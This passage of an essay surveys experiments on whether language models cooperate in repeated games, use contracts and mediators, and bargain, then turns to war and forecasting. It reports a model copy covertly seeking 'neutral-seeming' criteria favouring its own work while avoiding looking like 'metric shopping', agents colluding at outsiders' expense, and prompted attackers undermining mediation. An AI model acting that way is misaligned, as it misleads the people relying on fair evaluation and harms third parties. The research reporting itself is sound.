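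| Model | Type | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | Ordinary | 95 | 96 |
| OpenAI o1 | Reasoning | 16 | 20 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ordinary | 96 | 100 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Reasoning | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0 | 0 |

The reasoning models also gave less when they could split 100 points with a partner in any way. o1 less often gave up points to punish someone who had taken points from a third player. It did so 59 times out of 100, compared with 98 for GPT-4o.

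These pairs of models differ in more than whether they reason, so Li and Shirado also varied how much a single model, GPT-4o, reasoned. In the public goods game, it cooperated 96% of the time when it answered directly. When they had it write out five or six steps first, cooperation dropped by about 60%, and with 15 steps it cooperated 33% of the time. Asking it to reconsider its first answer lowered cooperation by a similar amount. This is the clearest evidence that reasoning itself can make a model less cooperative.

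The paper's title borrows a phrase from David Rand and colleagues, who found in 2012 that people who decided faster in a public goods game contributed more. Researchers still disagree about what explains that finding.

In these games, though, a player who wants as many points as possible should withhold, because there is only one round and the other players can't respond. A model that switches from cooperating to defecting has become less useful to the group, but it hasn't necessarily reasoned worse. The prompt also didn't specify whether the model should maximise its own points. It described the payoffs and described everything else as "uncertain".

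Li and Shirado then had groups of four models play ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, all-o1 groups earned 740, and mixed groups fell in between. The researchers told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would repeat, because they wanted to avoid prompting textbook strategies and end-of-game effects. The results show how much o1's behaviour reduced the group's earnings, but we can infer little from them about how o1 would have behaved if it had known the game would repeat.

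### Language models with a future

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of the same model played a 15-round public goods game. Each copy got 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. It could choose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and one whose members couldn't. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from its target.

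The ordinary model Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.71 tokens per round, about as much as people had in a similar experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.39. This appears to be the same pattern as in Li and Shirado's games, but here players could reward and punish each other in later rounds.

Within one model, by contrast, more reasoning increased contributions, but it also reduced earnings. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3-mini contributed an average of 9.28, 11.07 and 12.57 tokens, while its earnings fell from 43.71 tokens per round to 41.47 and 36.95. At high effort, the copies earned less than the 40 tokens each would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. The losses from punishment probably outweighed the gains from higher contributions, because punishment destroys four tokens for every one spent and the copies used it more as effort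 increased.

A high rate of cooperation isn't always a sign of good reasoning. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% of the time when their partners changed, as one would expect if they were partly protecting a relationship. Most of the language models cooperated about as often in both cases. One, Qwen, cooperated in every round of every game, which would make it easy to exploit.

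Better reasoners might therefore be more selective about whom they cooperate with, without cooperating more overall. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against scripted partners. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and forgave some defections. An extortionate one exploited the model often and cooperated just enough to keep it cooperating. Three newer reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. Three older non-reasoning models cooperated 74.4% of the time with generous partners.

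The researchers also included a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, sometimes explaining that they were matching a hostile partner. The newer ones cooperated every time, which shows a better understanding of the game.

De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their newer models also differed from the older ones in training data, size and safety training. In the main comparison, the newer models also had to explain every choice, while the older ones didn't. In the harmony game, the newer models still did better than the older ones when the researchers reduced their thinking time, so some of the improvement probably came from training rather than longer thought.

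### Grudges

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that longer memories often make language models cooperate less, although in principle they help cooperation by letting players reward and punish each other more accurately. The researchers tested seven models in four repeated games: a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Traveler's Dilemma, a public goods game and a game of trust. The models knew that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, up to a maximum of 500 rounds, and the researchers told them to aim for the most points in the long run. The researchers varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80.

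With a future that long, cooperation is easy to support in theory. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it could see two rounds and 21% when it could see 80. Five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, regardless of how much history they could see. But for one of them, the larger GPT-OSS-120B, cooperation fell from 75% to 4% in the public goods game.

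A single defection stayed on record for 80 rounds, and the models kept retaliating over it. When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 remembered rounds in the trust game with invented rounds of cooperation, the models recovered much of their willingness to cooperate. The loss of cooperation therefore depended more on what the record contained than on its length.

Writing out their reasoning often made the models cooperate less. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it gave only a decision and 6.9% when it reasoned first. Those figures come from the game in which reasoning hurt this model most, but the researchers found that removing written reasoning generally reduced the decline in cooperation. The models had been told to maximise their long-run points and reasoning led them to earn fewer, so they failed at their stated goal, unlike o1 when it defected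 in a single round. A better reasoner would have seen that continuing to punish past defections for 80 rounds was lowering its score.

### The last round again

If models reasoned like the players in the theory, a known last round would make them defect, at least at the end. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tested 25 models on several kinds of game, including ten cooperation games, and told them how many rounds they would play. The table shows how often five of them cooperated in ten-round games.

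| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Only GPT-5 Nano behaved roughly as full backward induction predicts, and it may have defected by default, since it hardly responded to its opponent's moves. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds and then stopped altogether, much like the reputation builders described by Kreps and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 played the last round like the earlier ones. De Melo and colleagues found a similar split when models had generous partners, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperating in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defecting.

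A model that defects only in the last round has recognised that the game is ending, but it hasn't necessarily reasoned backward from the end to earlier rounds. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that a model with 32 billion parameters contributed more when a game was open-ended than when it had a fixed length. Neither this model nor the smaller ones tested in the paper used backward induction. The 32-billion-parameter model seemed to have learned that open-ended games call for cooperation, without working out what should happen in each round.

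Researchers can also misjudge models. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that models cooperated 89–95% of the time across 15 rounds. Its first version compared this with the prediction that players would always defect. A later version withdrew the comparison because the prompt hadn't specified when the game would end, and cooperation can be rational for a player who doesn't know.

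### Is it the reasoning or the training?

One explanation for these results is that reasoning makes language models selfish. Another is that their training and instructions determine what they try to achieve, and reasoning only helps them pursue it. The best way to distinguish between these explanations is to vary how much a single model reasons and keep everything else the same.

Comparisons of models with more and less reasoning give conflicting results. More written reasoning made GPT-4o cooperate much less in a single round and made several of Liu and colleagues' models more vengeful, but more reasoning effort made o3-mini contribute more. The 25-model study found almost no effect in two models with a thinking mode. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with thinking and 39.8% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with it and 28.5% without it. The reasoning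 model DeepSeek-R1 cooperated somewhat more than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 (36.6% against 31.0%), although it had cooperated less in Li and Shirado's single-round games. In all three pairs, thinking improved strategic skill, including in the centipede game, and made the models better at working out what an opponent would do, but it barely changed their willingness to cooperate.

Models can defect without long reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 answered directly in Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma and still defected 97 times out of 100.

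Training seems to explain cooperation better than reasoning ability does. The 25 models differed little in how well they coordinated, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer predicted cooperation better than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability did. Anthropic's four largest models all fell between 69% and 71.5%. But rates varied widely within other companies, from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's models and from 1.5% to 53.7% for OpenAI's, so whatever shapes cooperation can change from one model to the next.

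Earlier tournaments give another reason not to treat these differences as fixed traits of each company's models. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) ran tournaments with increasingly high chances that a game would end after any given round. Google's Gemini became more ruthless as the chance rose, and defected in every round once it reached 75%. OpenAI's model became more forgiving as the chance rose from 10% to 25%, even though it could expect fewer future rounds in which to benefit from cooperation. In the 25-model study, less than a year later, some of OpenAI's newer models almost always defected, while Google's newer ones cooperated until the last round.

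The comparison between developers also has weaknesses. The nine most capable models played only against scripted opponents, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent, while the other 16 also played each other. Some of the gap between large and small models may come from this difference in opponents. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the strongest available.

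Prompts matter because a model has to infer its goal if the prompt doesn't state one. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o break the public goods game into steps, one of its lists ended with a step to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although the instructions hadn't asked for self-interest. The model may have taken the task for a textbook exercise, where the expected answer is to contribute nothing. If so, reasoning lowered cooperation by changing the goal the model inferred, and a prompt that stated the goal might have produced a different result. *CoopEval* instead changes the rules of the game so that even a self-interested player has reason to cooperate.

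Liu and colleagues came closest to changing the style of reasoning directly. They further trained Mistral-7B, a small model whose cooperation had declined in all four games, on examples of written reasoning about long-term results in the public goods game. They chose the examples for their reasoning, not for the decisions at the end. With 80 rounds of history, cooperation in the public goods game rose from 50% to nearly 100%. It also rose in the three games not in the training examples, from 85% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 17% to 96% in the Traveler's Dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. The model's scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding stayed about the same or improved slightly.

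That result shows that more reasoning doesn't always mean less cooperation, since the trained model still reasoned before every choice. It doesn't show whether the model learned foresight or just a habit of cooperating, because 98% of the examples that included reasoning about the future also ended in cooperation. A game with a known last round could help distinguish the two, because a model that had learned to look ahead for its own benefit would stop cooperating at the end, while one that had learned a habit of cooperating would continue.

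## What do contracts, mediators and reputation add?

In a single round, Bill and Rose each gain by keeping their own cap, and better reasoning only makes that clearer to them. A contract or mediator can change what they gain.

### Two ways to get the caps swapped

Suppose Bill and Rose sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator an amount t:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
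|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| Defect | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

If Rose cooperates, Bill gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. If she defects, he gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gained him exactly 1 in the original game whatever Rose did, so he now does better by cooperating in both cases if t is more than 1. The same holds for Rose. With a payment of 0.5 they would both still defect, while the payment of 2 in the earlier cap contract is more than enough. If the contract works, nobody has to pay, but both players must believe that someone would collect the payment from a defector.

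In *CoopEval*, a contract also takes effect only if every player agrees to it. To justify this rule, Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that one-sided promises of payment don't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

A mediator can get the same result without moving any payoff between the players. It offers to choose on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, and it announces its plan beforehand: if both players delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that one. These are Bill's payoffs:

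| | Bill delegates | Bill defects | Bill cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose delegates | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose defects | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose cooperates | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Delegating never gives Bill less than defecting, and it gives him more if Rose also delegates. The condition in the mediator's plan is essential because a self-interested player wouldn't use a mediator that cooperated for anyone who asked. Such a mediator would leave a lone delegator with nothing.

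A reputation system works when players keep changing partners but can look up each other's records. One rule that sustains cooperation labels every player "good" at the start and changes a player's label to "bad" if they defect against a good partner. Players cooperate when everyone in the match is good and defect otherwise. To apply this rule, Rose has to know both whether Bill defected last week and whether his partner was good at the time. Otherwise, she will punish people for punishing defectors.

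Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all these mechanisms. If every player strictly prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the game, a suitable contract or mediator lets them reach that outcome in equilibrium. They can also reach it through repetition, or through reputation with full records, if another round is likely enough. Under repetition, Bill and Rose would need at least a 50% chance of another round. If the records show only a partner's own recent choices, the result is weaker, because it may rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

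The list of contracts, mediators and reputation leaves out talk because talk would not solve Rose and Bill's problem. It solved the two workers' problem with the levers, but Bill gains by keeping his cap whatever Rose says about hers.

### Testing the mechanisms on language models

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models would reach these outcomes. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and told each model to maximise its own points. The models played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Traveler's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a game of trust in every combination of partners, making more than 50,000 decisions in total.

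With repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and players saw the last three rounds. For contracts and mediators, each model wrote a proposal, the models voted, and the proposal with the most approvals was used in the game.

The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

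| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.227 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.321 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated regularly. The other models exploited it, and selection removed it. With a mediator, GPT-4o again earned the least (0.243, against about 0.86 for Claude and both versions of Gemini), this time because it often failed to delegate to it. The newer models were less generous than GPT-4o when generosity lowered their own scores, but they were much better at using an arrangement that rewarded cooperation. In their written reasoning, they mostly justified cooperating as the way to maximise their own score.

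Selection could therefore favour cooperation or eliminate it, depending on the rules. This matters if people copy or hire whichever agents earn the most. But the simulation only changed the shares of six existing models, none of which had been built to abuse the mechanisms.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested mechanisms against deliberate attackers. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two, so they had to trade. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back. Ng and Shen added as many as 16 disruptive agents over 200 rounds. Of the eight arrangements, mediation held up best. They then wrote six versions of a prompt designed to make attackers defeat mediation, and the most successful lowered honest agents' gains by 13.3% without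 stopping trade.

### Why available cooperation goes unused

Even if all the mechanisms can support full cooperation, the theorem doesn't rule out worse equilibria, which is one reason for the gap between 0.227 and 0.801. If Rose is going to reject every contract and defect, Bill gains nothing by accepting one. Mechanisms can turn a social dilemma into a problem of equilibrium selection, which reasoning alone doesn't always solve.

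In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was lower in the other two games. One good proposal was often enough, since the models could vote for it. Some failures were plain mistakes. For example, GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one choice was best and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

A model could also agree to a contract that was bad for it. In the public goods game, each player gets 1 point if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everyone does. Under contracts, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 and Claude 0.85, although Claude's results varied widely. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The high average for contracts therefore includes some very unequal deals.

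The models had the most trouble with reputation. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, so a bad record hurt a player. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet, so a good record was no better than none. They also did worse when they had more information about their partners' past partners, although in theory that information should help. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that agents found some mechanisms easier to understand than others. A contract shows directly how it changes the payoffs, whereas a player has to work out what a partner's history predicts. The models also had no way to agree on what counted as bad behaviour, so a reputation system with a stated norm might do better.

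More capable agents would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they would still need a reason to expect others to use the mechanism too.

### Bargaining at almost no cost

In *CoopEval*, the researchers set up the mechanisms and the models only filled in the terms. Capable agents might build such arrangements themselves. The classic reason for optimism comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that parties can settle conflicts like pollution by private agreement if rights are clear and bargaining costs little.

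Suppose a factory's smoke does 1 unit of harm to each of 100 neighbours, and a filter would cost 60. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbours can offer it 80 to install the filter. The factory gains 20, and each neighbour pays 0.80 to avoid a loss of 1. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the factory buys the filter because compensating them would cost 100. The air gets cleaned either way, and the starting rights only determine who pays. But if the factory has the right to pollute and it costs the neighbours more than 40 to find each other, negotiate and write a contract, the deal isn't worth making.

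In his 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier argues that AI agents could cut those costs to almost nothing. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, a delivery truck's agent sees a higher price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and either pays the residents or takes another route. If someone on the street needs to get to hospital, the price drops to zero. In another example, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a price for a factory's emissions.

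Current models can negotiate some deals of their own. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models cross a board of coloured squares, where each needed chips that the other held. In one version, a player could promise chips for a partner's later moves and then break the promise. The researchers found that contracts the players negotiated themselves could improve their joint results more than ordinary trading did. Under the strictest contracts, software transferred the chips automatically and gave a score of zero to any player who didn't have enough.

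Making bargaining easier can also create problems. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make searching, communicating and contracting easier, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to read. They leave the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. Congestion can be severe. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents that shared a limited job queue and had no other way to coordinate sent 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted 117 of them. This is another social dilemma, because each agent could improve its own chances by sending more requests.

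A deeper objection is that negotiation costs may not be the main obstacle. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm that replaces workers with AI saves money, but the resulting fall in demand hurts all the other firms. The paper argues that automating too much would remain each firm's best choice even if negotiation were free. Coase accepted that private bargaining breaks down when very many parties are involved.

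The factory's neighbours have this problem too. If 99 of them pay 0.80 each, they raise 79.20, which still covers the filter. The last neighbour can keep 0.80 and breathe clean air anyway, and every other neighbour can reason the same way. They could agree that the deal fails unless everyone signs. Refusing would then mean living with the smoke, but any one of them could hold out for a better share. The other 99 would still gain by going ahead without the holdout, so their threat to abandon the deal isn't very convincing.

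Krier proposes a way to deal with holdouts. In a dispute over a new building, homeowners could each privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would combine these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Homeowners who habitually asked for absurd sums could lose voting weight or pay a tax on the price they claimed. Agents could collect and combine the entries by consent, but a tax requires someone with the power to make unwilling people pay.

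### Who enforces the rules?

Every enforced deal described so far relied on an enforcer that the players didn't have to create, pay for or watch. The researchers' software collected the penalties and carried out the mediators' plans. Krier relies on the state, and says a court must be able to make a trucking company pay the fee its agent agreed to if the company refuses. He also concedes that no outside court can hold a government to its own promises.

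Enforcement is itself a public good. In the public goods game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran, each contributed token became 1.6 tokens for the group. If the threat of punishment persuades a free rider in a group of seven to contribute 20 tokens, the members share 32 and each gets about 4.6, including those who never paid to punish anyone. Each member would therefore prefer that someone else punished free riders.

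In that game, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose the group that allowed rewards and punishments at least 97% of the time, and about 93% of the people in a similar experiment had joined such a group by the end. OpenAI's reasoning models were less consistent. o1-mini joined 28% of the time and o1-preview 48%, while o3-mini ranged from 43% to 100% depending on its reasoning effort. The people punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the opposite. The researchers ran these tests in early 2025, mostly on models from 2024, and gave the models no stated goal, so the reluctance of some models may not carry over to newer ones. Still, the results show that agents that can see the advantages of free riding don't necessarily choose rules against it.

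An enforcer also has to be trustworthy. If Bill and Rose's contract depends on a collector, the collector might keep the payment or take a bribe. In a simulated town of agents built on one Grok model, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, found that a central host protected everyone only while it was honest, and that the agents did nothing effective about it when it cheated. (The researchers had designed the decentralised system that they compared it with.)

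Agents can avoid some of this by relying on repetition, since players can punish each other themselves by withdrawing cooperation. In *CoopEval*, repetition led to nearly full cooperation after selection. But it works best between partners who expect to meet again, and many strangers don't.

Even a perfect enforcer can act only on what it can check and what the contract covers. Ng and Shen cite a 2026 proof by Huang and colleagues that when contracts leave gaps, no mechanism can bring self-interested agents all the way to the best outcome for the group. Agents that care about the group's welfare can reach it, but then the outcome depends partly on their values.

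### Agreeing on the rules

Agents may all want rules but disagree about which ones. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven units of fish per round. In one version, the agents could propose laws as short computer programs, and software enforced any law that won a majority vote.

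When the lake could supply 50 units per round and the agents needed 35, the share of groups that survived without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without lawmaking to 75% with it. This gain was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons. When the lake could supply only 28 units, the share was 0% without lawmaking and 2.5% with it.

The agents knew what kind of law might save the group. Across all versions, about one proposal in six would have removed a member named in the preview, but only 1.6% of those passed. When Rehm replayed votes on one such law, 8% were in favour if the preview named the member who would have to leave immediately, compared with 55% if the removal would happen only in a later crisis.

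Letting the agents reason at greater length raised survival in the poor fishery to 27.5%, and so did giving the group 100 units of savings. Longer reasoning helped the agents pass harsh laws, and every group that succeeded this way had removed a member. Savings mostly spared the agents from choosing whom to remove, since ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members by sharing out the reserve.

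People have similar disputes over who should hold which rights before bargaining starts. In the factory example, both sides want a deal but disagree about whether the default should be a right to pollute or a right to clean air. Krier treats this as a political choice that bargaining can't settle. Wealth also affects the result, because a poor farmer who needs cash may sell a right cheaply to a rich factory.

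People outside a deal may have no say in it. Tewolde warns that agents can use a cooperation mechanism to benefit themselves at others' expense, as when sellers agree to keep prices high, which is a Pareto improvement among the sellers. Krier wants agents to represent the people harmed, but this would help only if those people had rights that the parties to the deal had to buy.

Anthropic did observe agents settling a dispute with rules they made themselves. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. In several runs with Mythos 5, the copies set up a tournament to see which version ran best, and the losers conceded. Nothing forced them to, although copies of one model working on an assignment had less at stake than rival firms would. Even here, the copy working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour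 Rust, while reminding itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". Anthropic concluded from its experiments as a whole that coordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence.

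## How much conflict would better forecasting prevent?

The copies of Mythos 5 settled their dispute easily by running a tournament to see whose program did best. Governments that disagree about who is stronger usually have no such test, and both sides lose lives and money if they find out by going to war. If they knew how the war would end, they could agree to the same terms without fighting.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, says the central puzzle about war is that wars keep happening despite the harm they do to both sides. The puzzle applies even to a war that a government wanted and won, since the winner would have done better to get the same terms without fighting. Something must have kept the two sides from finding a deal. If the obstacle was a bad forecast, more capable governments should fight less because they would forecast better.

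### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Suppose countries A and B claim a territory that is worth 100 to each. If they fight, A wins all of it with a probability of 0.6, and the war costs each side 10. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A on average and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A does better than fighting under any deal that gives it more than 50, and B does better under any deal that gives A less than 70, because B then gets more than 30. The deals that give A between 50 and 70 are the bargaining range, the set of deals that every party prefers to fighting.

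The range is 20 wide because the two sides' costs add up to 20. If A became stronger, the range would move but stay 20 wide. If A had a 0.8 chance of victory, for example, the range would run from 70 to 90.

The model assumes that the sides can divide the territory and that neither likes to gamble. Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because governments can offer money or concessions on other issues, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. Rivals can also use a lottery to allocate what they can't divide, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker. A leader who gains from a war while soldiers and taxpayers bear the losses might choose to fight even with a perfect forecast.

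Now suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B thinks A's chance is only 0.4. A won't accept less than 70 and B won't give up more than 50, so no deal satisfies both. In general, if V is the value of the prize, p_A is A's estimate of its own chance, p_B is B's estimate of A's chance, and c_A and c_B are the costs, there is no deal when

(p_A − p_B)V > c_A + c_B

The gap between the estimates is worth 40 here and the combined costs are only 20. The table compares this case with three others.

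| Case | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Cost to each side | A wants at least | B gives at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 0.6 | 0.6 | 10 | 50 | 70 |
| Both are too optimistic | 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 | 70 | 50 |
| Both make the same mistake | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10 | 70 | 90 |
| Both are too optimistic, but war costs more | 0.8 | 0.4 | 25 | 55 | 65 |

In the third case, both sides overrate A and can still make a deal, although B gives up more than it needs to. Disagreement removes the bargaining range, so two governments that relied on the same forecasting model might keep the peace even if the model was wrong.

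Forecasts could also help by showing governments how much a war would cost, as in the last case. If both governments had expected the war to cost 10 and then learned it would cost 25, they could make a deal without changing their minds about who would win. Each would only have to foresee its own losses, which it may be able to do without knowing the enemy's secrets.

### Mistakes about the same evidence

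The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". He attributed much of this disagreement to nationalism, crowd psychology and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. Fearon adds that wars are so complicated that even competent analysts can study the same weapons and tactics and reach different conclusions.

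Better forecasting should reduce both kinds of disagreement. The economist John Harsanyi held that two rational people with the same information should arrive at the same probabilities, but this assumes they held the same beliefs before they saw any evidence. Two AI systems with different training might start with different beliefs, and there have been too few wars between modern powers for the evidence to make their estimates converge quickly.

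The political scientist Robert Jervis described many of the errors that leaders make in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). For instance, they tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe and to see a plan behind a rival's uncoordinated moves. Jervis also explained why a general rule such as "be less suspicious" would not solve the problem. Reassurance can calm two frightened states that mistake each other's defences for preparations to attack, but it may encourage an aggressor that doubts the other side's will to fight. A leader has to work out which situation it is, which depends on intentions the rival may be hiding.

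Experiments show that people easily misjudge shared evidence once they have a side. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein described studies in which pairs of people negotiated as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both read the same case file and privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. The plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $14,500 more than the defendants'.

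When people learned which side they were on before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, even though delay cost both of them money. When they learned it afterwards, only 6% failed. Telling people about the bias didn't help, because they expected it in their opponents and not in themselves. In another experiment, having people list the weaknesses in their own case cut failures from 35% to 4%. An AI adviser could make such a list for a government, if the government wanted an assessment rather than an argument for war.

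### What an eager enemy reveals

Some disagreements would remain even if both sides reasoned perfectly, because each side knows something the other doesn't. A general might know that a new missile works, while the enemy has only heard rumours. The two governments could share what they know, but each may have reasons to hide its strengths or to bluff. Still, a good reasoner can learn something about the enemy's secrets from the enemy's willingness to fight.

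Fey and Ramsay illustrate this with a dice game in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007). Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee, and the player with the higher number wins 1 point from the other. No points change hands in a tie. If either refuses, both get 0.

A naive Alice would play with a 4, 5 or 6, since those rolls beat or tie most others. But if Bob thinks the same way, he plays only with a 4 or higher, so Alice can't win with a 4 and should refuse. Bob should refuse with a 4 for the same reason. Once both play only with a 5 or 6, a 5 can't win. If both hold out for a 6, they always tie and lose the fee, so neither should play even with a 6.

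Fey and Ramsay conclude that mutual optimism can't cause war between rational sides if war happens only when both choose to fight and either can choose a settlement instead. Each side should take the other's willingness to fight as a sign that its own chances are worse than it thought.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that a government can't normally impose peace on an enemy that prefers war. In their model, one side makes a final offer and the other, B, accepts it or fights. Suppose B has a 0.75 probability of winning if it is strong and 0.25 if it is weak, and only B knows which it is. If the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10, a strong B will accept 65 or more and a weak B will accept 15 or more.

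If A offers 65, it keeps 35 for certain. If it offers 15, it keeps 85 if B is weak, but if B is strong, there is a war, which is worth 25 − 10 = 15 to A. If A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong, the low offer is worth 50 on average, so A makes the low offer, knowing there is an even chance of war. The low offer is better for A on average as long as the chance that B is strong is below about 71%.

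A hasn't made a mistake here. A would make the same offer after more careful reasoning, and a better forecast would help only if it revealed which kind of party B is.

Fey and Ramsay had anticipated part of this. Once B turns down the low offer, A knows that B is strong and would rather make a new offer of 65 than fight. Slantchev and Tarar reply that A can infer B's strength from the refusal only because refusing can lead to war. If A could always prevent the war by making a new offer, it would never have to offer anything better than the existing borders.

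In a second paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) let either side start a war and still reject mutual optimism as the explanation. They say that Slantchev and Tarar count A as optimistic when it merely expects B to accept its offer. In the example above, A would count as optimistic even if it thought B was 70% likely to be strong, which would give A only a 40% chance of winning a war. Fey and Ramsay compare the problem to an office shared by two students. If the light is on when both are in, that doesn't mean it took both of them to switch it on. Fey and Ramsay find that one side's optimism is enough to create a risk of war, and that in some cases two pessimistic sides will fight.

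Much of this dispute concerns what "mutual optimism" should mean. Neither pair of researchers denies that hidden facts can lead rational governments into war.

Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, gives a reason the lesson of the dice game may not hold in practice. A country may want to fight because it cares deeply about the issue, even if it expects to lose. If Bob sometimes enjoys playing whatever he rolls, Alice learns much less about his die when he agrees to play. Debs argues that Russian leaders in July 1914 had little confidence in victory but were determined to fight. Their German enemies and French allies both welcomed the Russian mobilisation.

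### How many wars begin with a mistake?

Researchers have no reliable estimate of what share of wars better forecasting would have prevented. According to Fearon, most historians and political scientists think that leaders wanted many or most of the wars they began, and that only a few wars, perhaps including the First World War, were unwanted. But a leader may want a war only because of a bad forecast. Commonly cited miscalculations include Japan's view in 1941 of how long the United States would fight and American expectations in 1950 about whether China would defend North Korea.

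The outcome of a war is poor evidence that a country misjudged its chances. A country with a 30% chance of winning will usually lose, but it may have known the odds and judged the prize worth the risk. Leaders' predictions beforehand aren't much better evidence. As Debs points out, predicting a quick victory helps to motivate troops and protects a leader's honour, so leaders may predict one without believing it.

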